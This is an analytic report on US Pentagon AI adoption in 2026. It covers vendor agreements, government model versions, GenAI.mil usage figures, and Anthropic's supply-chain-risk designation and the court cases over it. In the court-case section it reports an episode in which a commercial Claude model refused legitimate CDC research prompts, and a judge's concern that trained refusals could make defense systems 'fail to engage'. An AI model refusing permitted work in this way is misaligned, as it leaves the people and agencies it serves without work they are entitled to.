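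On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a much larger group of companies. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection. SpaceX was on the list because it now includes xAI. The Pentagon then added Oracle, bringing the total to eight.

The companies don't all supply the same thing. OpenAI, Google and xAI are known for their own models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds that can host other companies' models. Nvidia mainly makes chips but also supplies open models. The announcement of eight agreements therefore does not mean that eight rival models were in use on classified networks.

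SiliconANGLE wrote that the Pentagon would offer the companies' products through GenAI.mil. That portal is unclassified, whereas the Pentagon's announcement concerned its classified IL6 and IL7 environments. The announcement said the models would help combine data, improve understanding of a situation and "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the aim was "absolute decision superiority". Warren took this to suggest that the Pentagon intended to use the models in target selection. That may be right, but the phrase is broad and could equally refer to producing intelligence reports faster.

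Reflection had raised $2 billion in 2025 but still had no public model when the Pentagon named it. The Pentagon may have tried an unreleased model in private. If it did not, it gave a company with nothing to deploy the same status as OpenAI and Google, whose models military personnel could already use.

Warren asked what criteria the Pentagon had used to choose Reflection. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, but her letter contains no evidence that anyone did.

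Her other questions, sent on 6 July 2026, covered most of what the public could not find out:

- **Terms:** whether all eight companies had accepted the same language, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms than it offered Anthropic.
- **OpenAI:** whether its terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February.
- **Surveillance:** whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, including data it has bought.
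- **Weapons:** whether it uses or plans to use AI in any military context without human oversight, and how it checks targeting information that AI produces.
- **Choice of model:** how it decides which model to use for a task, and whether it tests rival models for accuracy first.

The last two questions matter more for safety than the number of suppliers. If the Pentagon can swap one model for another, it needs to know that the replacement is as accurate at the same task, and a shared clause on lawful use doesn't establish that.

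Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She had already written in March, and she now asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as practicable. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the classified-network agreements with Google and xAI.

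## Government versions of the models and the Pentagon's chatbot portal

Outsiders can learn more about the products that military staff use than about the contracts for them. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google have each released a government-specific model, meaning a version of a commercial model or a separately hosted service that is available only to government customers. These products differ from the public ones mainly in where they run and what data they are allowed to hold. The developers have disclosed much less about whether the models also behave differently.

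### Five government versions

OpenAI released ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025, a year after deleting its ban on military use and almost five months before its first announced Pentagon contract. Agencies install it in their own part of Microsoft's commercial or government cloud and manage security themselves. It has much the same features as ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. OpenAI suggested this arrangement would help agencies meet demanding security standards, including IL5, but each agency still had to approve its own system. OpenAI announced no change in what the model refuses to do.

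In June 2025, Anthropic released Claude Gov, a modified version of its Claude model for agencies that work with classified information. Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less often when given classified material and better interprets intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages important to national security. It published no test results with these claims and no price. Anthropic could reduce refusals without loosening its rules on use. For example, it could stop Claude from refusing to summarize a report because it is marked Secret, which would make the model useful to an analyst cleared to read the report, and still ban weapons design.

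xAI announced Grok for Government on 14 July 2025, but it did not reach the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal until 31 August 2026. The Pentagon names the supplier there as Starshield AI. Users can choose between automatic, fast and expert modes, and can save projects and reusable "playbooks", according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The Pentagon's own examples of its use, which TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* quotes, are market research for procurement staff and supply-chain management for logisticians.

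Google followed in August 2025 with Gemini for Government. On the portal it offers chat, research functions and answers drawn from documents that users upload. Joshua Marcuse, director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, argues in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that government versions no longer lag behind the public ones. He cites Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released to consumers and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. He writes that a year earlier, many vendors planned to charge the government for upgrades, if they offered them at all.

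ChatGPT Mil arrived on the same day as Grok. The Department of War described it as a familiar commercial product in a secure environment, with chat, files, projects and custom chatbots, and more features to come. OpenAI had promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data from the portal would stay in the government's environment and that it would not use the data to train its public or commercial models.

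There is some evidence that these last three products differ in what they refuse. Google and xAI had reportedly removed some of their models' restrictions by February 2026. Albergotti also reported that OpenAI was offering the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails, though OpenAI called its product "custom" that week. Both descriptions can be right if OpenAI customized the hosting but not the model's refusals. But the Pentagon did not name the underlying model when it launched ChatGPT Mil six months later, so it is hard to tell whether Albergotti's description still applied.

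### Near-free prices

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that a federal agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, Claude for $1 or Gemini for Government for 47 cents. In September it added Grok for 42 cents. Of these introductory offers, OpenAI's lasted a year, xAI's lasted 18 months, and Google's ran through 2026.

The companies presumably hoped that agencies would come to rely on the models and later pay full price. Until then, spending is almost useless as a measure of use, since a million people could use a service heavily while adding very little to the spending recorded in contract data. A list of the agencies that kept paying after the offers ended would be more informative.

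The Pentagon may have paid more for its own portal. Neither it nor OpenAI gave a price when they announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil.

### GenAI.mil and its network

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government as its only model. Marcuse writes that the launch came 54 days after the order. An article from Joint Base San Antonio describes posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth that reassured staff the new tool was legitimate. Hegseth wrote that it was available on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. By early February, all but one of the military services had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop.

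Military staff already had the chatbots NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage before GenAI.mil launched, and some questioned what the new portal added, as BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported. Even so, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said only "maybe 80,000" people across the department used AI before the launch, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Constantin treated that figure as the number of people using the portal itself at launch, which makes the portal's growth look even steeper.

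The portal operates at IL5, so it can't hold classified information. Articles are sometimes unclear about this. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, wrote in July that the platform already hosted several companies' products at IL6 and IL7, but also quoted Stanley as saying that the Pentagon was only "looking at" moving it to higher classification levels. The IL6 and IL7 claim probably refers to the separate agreements of May 2026.

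Unclassified data can become sensitive when a model combines it. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If an AI system has maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment information, a user could ask it which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer would be an assessment of military weaknesses that none of the original documents contains. The IL5 grade covers the data that goes in, but someone still has to judge how sensitive the answers are.

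Officials describe the portal as a tool for office work. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that they did not want to use OpenAI's models for combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for combat use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the same distinction in June, saying he was talking about "the average employee" and not about troops in Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

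But office work in a military headquarters can affect operations. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that some of the portal's agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, in place of manuals. A wrong answer from such an agent could have much worse consequences than a badly drafted memo.

### Why ChatGPT took almost seven months to arrive

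OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. The Department of War publicized the partnership the same day in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Staff got access on 31 August, 203 days later.

Much of the delay came from security work that started only in February. A defense official told Nextgov that controlled unclassified information cannot go into a commercial model, so the Pentagon needed a version of ChatGPT in a separate environment. In June, an OpenAI official expected to finish that version in early July, but it was about eight weeks late.

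A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. None of the officials explained which step caused the delay from July to August.

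A dispute over terms is a less likely explanation. OpenAI had settled its internal debate before the February announcement and had already agreed to the "all lawful uses" clause. Grok's timetable also points to the security work. The Pentagon signed an agreement to add Grok around December 2025, and xAI had accepted the clause before OpenAI did, yet Grok arrived on the same day as ChatGPT. The Pentagon may have wanted to launch the two together, but it had no obvious reason to keep xAI waiting for more than eight months if Grok was ready.

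### Testing the official user figures

Officials have published a series of user counts for GenAI.mil. They do not all measure the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million unique users | Pentagon official |
| 1 May | More than 1.3 million users | Pentagon release |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million users | Stanley's statement to Congress |
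| 12 June | 1.5 million people using AI "every day" | Michael |
| June | Over 1.6 million people who have used it | Pentagon AI office |
| End of June | 1.7 million users | Stanley |
| 31 August | More than 1.7 million unique users since launch | Pentagon |
| 23 September | About 2 million people in a week | Stanley |

The 1.7 million figure counts unique users, meaning everyone who has ever used the portal, so it can never fall. TechRadar nevertheless described them as people "actively using" the portal, and Marcuse called them "active users."

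Officials also express the count as a share of different totals. Fortune (2026) compared the 1.7 million with a workforce of 3 million, which makes the share 57%. Michael puts the workforce at 3.5 million, which would make it 49%. Marcuse gives a share of 42%, which implies a population of about 4 million.

The number of prompts is a better guide to how much people use the portal. In its May release the Pentagon claimed "tens of millions" of prompts from 1.3 million users in five months. If that means somewhere between 20 million and 90 million, the averages are:

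- at the low end, 20 million ÷ 1.3 million = about 15 prompts per user, or 3 a month
- at the high end, 90 million ÷ 1.3 million = about 69 prompts per user, or 14 a month

CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) later reported a more exact figure from a LinkedIn post, in which the Pentagon's research and engineering office counted more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 per user, or roughly 9 a month. Many people joined partway through, so their monthly rate while they had access was somewhat higher. A single conversation can easily take five prompts, and at that rate the average user had about two conversations a month.

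An average can hide heavy use by a minority. Suppose a tenth of the 1.3 million users sent half of the prompts. Those 130,000 people would have sent about 219 prompts each, or 44 a month, which is roughly two every working day. The other 1.17 million would have sent about 24 each, or 5 a month. The published totals are consistent with this split, but also with nearly everyone using the portal a little.

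The prompt counts do not fit Michael's claim in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) that one and a half million people were "using AI every day". If each of them had sent one prompt per working day, they would have reached 57 million prompts in 38 working days, but users took about five months to send that many. Use may have been growing quickly by June, and Michael may have been including other AI tools, but he was describing the portal's launch at the time. He probably described everyone who had ever used the portal as a daily user, and Constantin then reported the figure that way.

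Stanley's September figure is the closest thing to a measure of repeat use. MeriTalk reported that up to 2 million people used the portal each week, while the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, refers to a single week. Either number is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's total of a little over 1.7 million users on 31 August. Even if all of them had returned in the same week, the portal would have needed almost 300,000 new users in just over three weeks. ChatGPT and Grok could have attracted many people when they arrived, and the August total may have been out of date, since Stanley had already given 1.7 million two months earlier. But Stanley's September figure may also have been a cumulative total.

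Document uploads provide some better evidence that people return. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents by the time of the LinkedIn post in May, and more than 11 million by August, according to Marcuse. Documents per user therefore rose from about 5.3 to 6.5, even though the newest users had had little time to upload any. Some of the earlier users must have kept using the portal. However, Marcuse's company supplies the portal and has an interest in presenting it as a success.

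Stanley told Congress that the Maven Smart System had over 50,000 users. That is about 4% of the number he gave for GenAI.mil, but Maven's users work much closer to military operations. The portal's size is good evidence of broad access to commercial models and moderate evidence of routine office use, but it is almost no evidence about use in combat.

### How many agents, and what counts as one

The Pentagon's counts of AI agents are even less consistent. An agent here is a version of the model that a user has set up for a particular task and that can carry out several steps by itself. In March 2026 Kelly announced Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets portal users build agents by describing them in ordinary language.

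A Pentagon official said that staff had built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The Pentagon claimed hundreds of thousands in its 1 May release, but two weeks later Stanley told Congress that the portal had deployed over 60,000. In June the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), again claimed "hundreds of thousands". However, Stanley put the number at more than 100,000 at the end of that month, and Marcuse still gave 100,000 in August.

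The most likely total is a little over 100,000 agents, since three separate accounts agree on it. Stanley's 60,000 might cover only the agents that people put into use after building them. The "hundreds of thousands" could come from confusing agents with sessions. A session is one person using one agent once, and the May LinkedIn post put the number of sessions at more than 870,000. But that is lower than the 1.1 million sessions that the official who spoke to Breaking Defense had already reported in mid-April. The post may have repeated an older figure, or the two offices may count sessions differently.

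Most of the agents get little use. The same official gave an average of about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent. Even if each session involved a different person, only about 15% of the portal's 1.2 million users would have run an agent in a given week. If all 1.1 million sessions took place in the five weeks after Agent Designer appeared, they averaged about 220,000 a week, so use may have begun to fall once people had tried the tool. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation will require, and a person is supposed to review these drafts.

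One user contradicts these counts. An unnamed US official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that GenAI.mil had no API access, that it did not work inside an email inbox, and that "I can't build agents." The article was published on 11 September, six months after Google introduced Agent Designer, and includes a photograph from July of the portal's task force teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

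The official and the Pentagon probably mean different things by "agent". Someone who uses AI tools at home may think of an agent as software that can read incoming email, open files and update other programs. Such an agent needs API access to connect to those programs. An agent built in the portal can follow instructions and work with the documents a user gives it, which is enough to draft a report but not to manage an inbox. The official's office may also have lacked the tool, or the official may not have heard of it. Taken literally, the complaint is wrong about the portal as a whole, but it is a useful warning against imagining 100,000 programs acting independently across military networks.

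### Users' accounts and claims of time saved

According to BGR, staff who used the portal early on liked it for writing memos, making slides and preparing award nominations, but some doubted that it could do much more. Others worried about invented answers and about the portal's use of stored Google search results, which the Pentagon had promoted as a safeguard against such answers. One defense official called the portal "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into."

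By September 2026, at least one manager required staff to use AI. The manager, another of the unnamed officials who spoke to Vincent, refused to see any work that the team had not "run through AI at least once", partly to force people to learn. Such orders make user counts weaker evidence of demand, because an employee who pastes in a finished document to satisfy the boss adds a user and a prompt to the totals even if the answer is useless.

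Training has not kept up with access. Stanley told Congress in May that the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000 people, about 2.5% of the users he reported. In June Michael said 50,000 had signed up and there was a waiting list. He compared the risks to those of using a web browser, which staff can also misuse despite policies against it. The comparison does not fit mistakes well, because a chatbot, unlike a browser, can write a plausible but false paragraph into a report.

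The official who complained about agents, who pays for Claude at home, also claimed to do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the four hours may reflect slow government computers as well as the limits of the portal.

Pentagon officials make equally dramatic claims in the other direction:

| Task | Time before | Time with AI | Who made the claim |
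|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours | Michael |
| Army cyber workflow | 100 hours | 15 hours | Capt. Ryan Hetrick |
| Incident report for the World Cup task force | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Capt. Ryan Hetrick |
| "Many tasks" | Months | Days | Pentagon AI office |

Hetrick's figures, which MeriTalk reported from a conference in November 2026, are the most credible of these. He leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, named the Army division whose soldiers his team worked with, and described what the team built. But the task force uses Maven and the War Data Platform as well as GenAI.mil, so the savings may not come from the portal. Michael gave his example as something an enthusiastic employee might say, and did not identify a report produced this way.

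None of these claims comes from a published study. In May 2026 Goargula AI News (2026), a news digest, noted that the Pentagon had not published independent measurements of productivity or quality. A fair test would give similar tasks to staff with and without the portal, count the time spent checking and correcting the model's work, and use graders who did not know which staff had the portal. Officials have instead selected a few tasks where AI helped a great deal.

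Judging by the prompt totals, the savings for most people are probably much smaller. Even if every prompt saved ten minutes, a generous guess, the average user's 44 prompts would have saved a little over seven hours in five months, or about an hour and a half a month.

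## Anthropic's models in classified systems, and their removal

Anthropic never dropped its limits on military use, yet its models were more deeply involved in military work than those of companies that had loosened their limits. The evidence for this is unusually good because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, and the two sides had to give judges emails, memos and sworn statements that would otherwise have stayed private.

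### Looser rules for military customers

Since 2024, Anthropic has made exceptions to its published usage policy for selected government agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described broader exceptions for the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the policy that Anthropic's partners accepted for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human involvement.

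Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor can't change what the model does.

Anthropic shapes each model's behavior through training before it hands the model over, and this became the central point in one of the two court cases.

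### Through Palantir and Amazon to classified networks

Anthropic reached the armed forces through contractors. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon servers authorized for Secret data. Because Palantir already had military customers and Amazon already had the authorization, Anthropic did not need its own Pentagon contract to start.

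Accounts differ on when the Pentagon began using Claude. Three appeals judges put it in 2024, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic gave March 2025 in its court petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Lin wrote in an order that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon added Claude Gov in March 2025, which helps reconcile the two dates.

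The Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's two limits as a security problem in those years. While the limits were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In June 2025, Claude also received authorization at IL4 and IL5, for sensitive unclassified data. The prototype agreement followed in July, after Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir.

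By early 2026, reporters were describing Claude as the only frontier model in classified systems, which is doubtful if taken literally. DW said Anthropic had been the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use before the dispute, and TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants* called Claude the only model authorized for classified operations. But Microsoft had announced an authorization for OpenAI's models at the Secret level in April 2025, and Scale AI claimed in 2024 that its version of Llama was on some classified networks.

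Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters in September 2026 that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent. Other models may have been available on classified networks, but by his account the department was not relying on them. Michael had a reason to stress this, because it justified buying from several suppliers. But he was also admitting to what he called a mistake by his own department, which makes the statement more credible.

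### Use in military operations

The best evidence that the military used Claude in operations comes from the court cases, where it does not depend on anonymous sources. The appeals judges wrote in April 2026 that the department had begun using Claude "in connection with various military operations". They did not name the operations in that passage or describe what Claude did.

Michael had been slightly more specific in a memo of 2 March, complaining that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" while military operations were under way. He was trying to show that Anthropic was unreliable, but his complaint makes sense only if the military had built Claude into those systems.

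He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made the remark to a company that supplies software for operations. Press reports have linked Claude to the January 2026 US operation against Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, and Michael may have meant that operation. But Lin refers only to an unnamed operation in her account of the facts. The court record is therefore much stronger evidence that Claude was used in operations than that it was used in the one against Maduro.

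Most of what is known about Claude's tasks concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* summarizes a BBC report in which people familiar with the system described it. Analysts use Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets. The technology also helped prepare one-page reports for the analysts' superiors.

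If an analyst has 500 intelligence reports about one area, a language model could pick out the 20 that seem to describe the same missile site, list the discrepancies between them and draft a page for the commander. The commander would still decide whether to strike, but the model would have influenced which sites the commander considered, and the page might omit a site the model overlooked.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Several news organizations reported that the military went on using Claude in the war:

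- *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command used it in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept.
- *The Washington Post*'s sources said that Maven, with Claude built in, was supplying real-time targeting and ranking targets by priority, according to Capital Brief.
- CBS News reported that the military used Claude after the order to phase it out, as Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed.
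- The BBC's sources said in October that its use in operations against Iran had continued until the week before, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

These four reports rest largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so they can't be counted as independent confirmations. They are still convincing on the basic point because they agree with each other and with the court documents, and because Trump's order allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude for six months. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, with humans making the final decisions, but that term is too general to confirm anything about Claude.

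The reports are much weaker evidence of how much Claude influenced any decision. "Target identification" could mean finding a place name in an intercepted message or recommending a building to bomb. The public evidence does not show how often officers acted on Claude's output or how often that output was wrong.

Anthropic may not know either. On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in that strike, and he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses its models, but it is not evidence for or against Claude's involvement in the strike.

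Anthropic's two limits allowed most of what the military was doing, and none of this reported targeting work clearly violated them. A system that suggests targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon. Before the designation, Amodei also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

### Two limits against "all lawful uses"

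The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept the "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks broke down over a follow-up agreement for classified networks, according to The Intercept.

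Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that the law lagged behind AI, and he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Reliable enough models could make the limit on autonomous warfare unnecessary, but not the limit on surveillance, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier.

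The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. In a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth had little room to compromise by then, because on 9 January he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

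Michael also stated in a court declaration that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing an incoming missile might not have time to call. But as Michael described it, the call would relax a ban, not add an approval step to ordinary operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

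The Pentagon's concern is strongest where it is unclear what a ban covers. An officer may not know whether a partly automated air defense system counts as autonomous warfare, and may hesitate to use it if a contractor could later call that a breach. Clearer definitions would reduce this problem without lifting the ban. The two sides seem to have been nearing such wording. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael sent Amodei another draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

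Some officials may not have wanted a compromise. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that senior Pentagon officials had long been unhappy with the company and welcomed the chance to quarrel with it in public.

Hegseth ended the February meeting with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law he could use to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Hegseth may have been bargaining, but the second threat would have been pointless if he could easily have bought an equivalent model elsewhere. He had also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in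 the same meeting.

### The designation and the two court rulings

Trump announced the ban on Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed. On 3 March, Hegseth issued formal findings under two laws that each allow the department to exclude a supplier that poses a supply chain risk. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

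The two laws led to two cases, which ended differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing the Pentagon. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude, in the law's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter.

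The two judges also seem to disagree on whether the developer can stop the model from working when it is needed, a factual question that matters for any military that relies on a commercial model.

Lin found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after handing it to the Pentagon or its contractor. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one, because it can't patch a model like ordinary software. The government first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

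Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic could do before delivering a model. He reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This can be true even if Lin is right that Anthropic has no control after delivery, because Anthropic could, in principle, train its next model to refuse a task that the contract forbids.

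The Pentagon has some protection against that, because cloud providers and the department test every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests would probably catch a model that refused all targeting work, but they might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances, which could be the ones that matter most in a war.

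The evidence that Claude had refused government work is thin. The D.C. Circuit relied on restrictions that had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes this evidence as refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency. That matches a 2025 episode in Lin's order, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial model rejected some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The episode shows that trained refusals can interfere with legitimate government work. But it involved a health agency and a model that Anthropic had not adapted for government, so it is poor evidence of how Claude Gov behaved on classified military systems.

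The judges also treated the executive's question about the military operation differently. The D.C. Circuit saw it as part of a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred that use, which left the Pentagon unsure what to expect of Claude. Lin observed that it was unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job, and that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Neither court suggested that Claude failed during the operation.

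Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, did not think the law was meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The California ruling remains in force, but it does not help Anthropic keep its Pentagon business, because Lin never required the department to use Claude and the other designation stands.

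### How long the removal took

The time the Pentagon needed to remove Claude is a rough measure of how deeply it had adopted the model, because an organization can switch off a product in a day if nobody depends on it. This measure doesn't rely on what Anthropic or its rivals said about themselves.

Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave heavy users "like the Department of War" six months. Hegseth likewise required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products.

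The table shows how long different users took, counting from Trump's order.

| User | Reported step | Time after 27 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Same day |
| Treasury | Claude no longer available on its systems | About a week |
| Marine Corps | Would not use Claude within Maven | Three weeks |
| Pentagon, Maven | Claude replaced "months ago", as of 10 September | At most 4½ months, if "months" means at least two |
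| Pentagon, classified systems overall | About 90% moved, as of 10 September | 6½ months |
| Pentagon, all systems | Use ended | At least 7 months |

The civilian agencies could act quickly partly because they could do without Claude for a while. On 2 March, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" while the department was already turning Claude off. The Pentagon could hardly turn off intelligence software while still looking for alternatives in the first week of a war.

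Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, report that Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps program called Project Dynamis, cited the Pentagon's new guidance when he said the service would not be using Claude in Maven. The Marine Corps entry is uncertain because he may have meant that the Marines would stop using Claude there, or that they would never start.

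On 1 May the military was still using Claude, TAG24 reported. By 8 June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Three months of the 180 days had passed by then.

Michael gave the first public figure for progress on 10 September, nine days after the deadline. He said that "about 90%" had moved, that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Lawyers writing on Mondaq also gave 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all activity involving Anthropic.

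Michael did not explain what the 90% was a percentage of. The last 10% could still have handled most of the department's Claude queries if he was counting systems, or could have been a long list of minor tools if he was counting queries. His forecast was plausible, because if the department had removed 90% in the 189 days since the March order, at that pace it would have finished on 1 October. But migrations often slow toward the end because teams leave the hardest systems until last.

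In October a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The spokesperson did not say when use ended. The BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff were still using Claude the week before the announcement, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. The department had already missed its first deadline by about four weeks or more. If the sources were right, it either finished in the last days of September or missed its second deadline too.

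The lawsuits probably don't explain the delay. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March but expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

The war is a better explanation. The D.C. Circuit judges wrote in April that they were reluctant to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". They meant this as a reason not to interfere with the ban, but the conflict also gave commanders a reason to keep a working tool until its replacement was ready.

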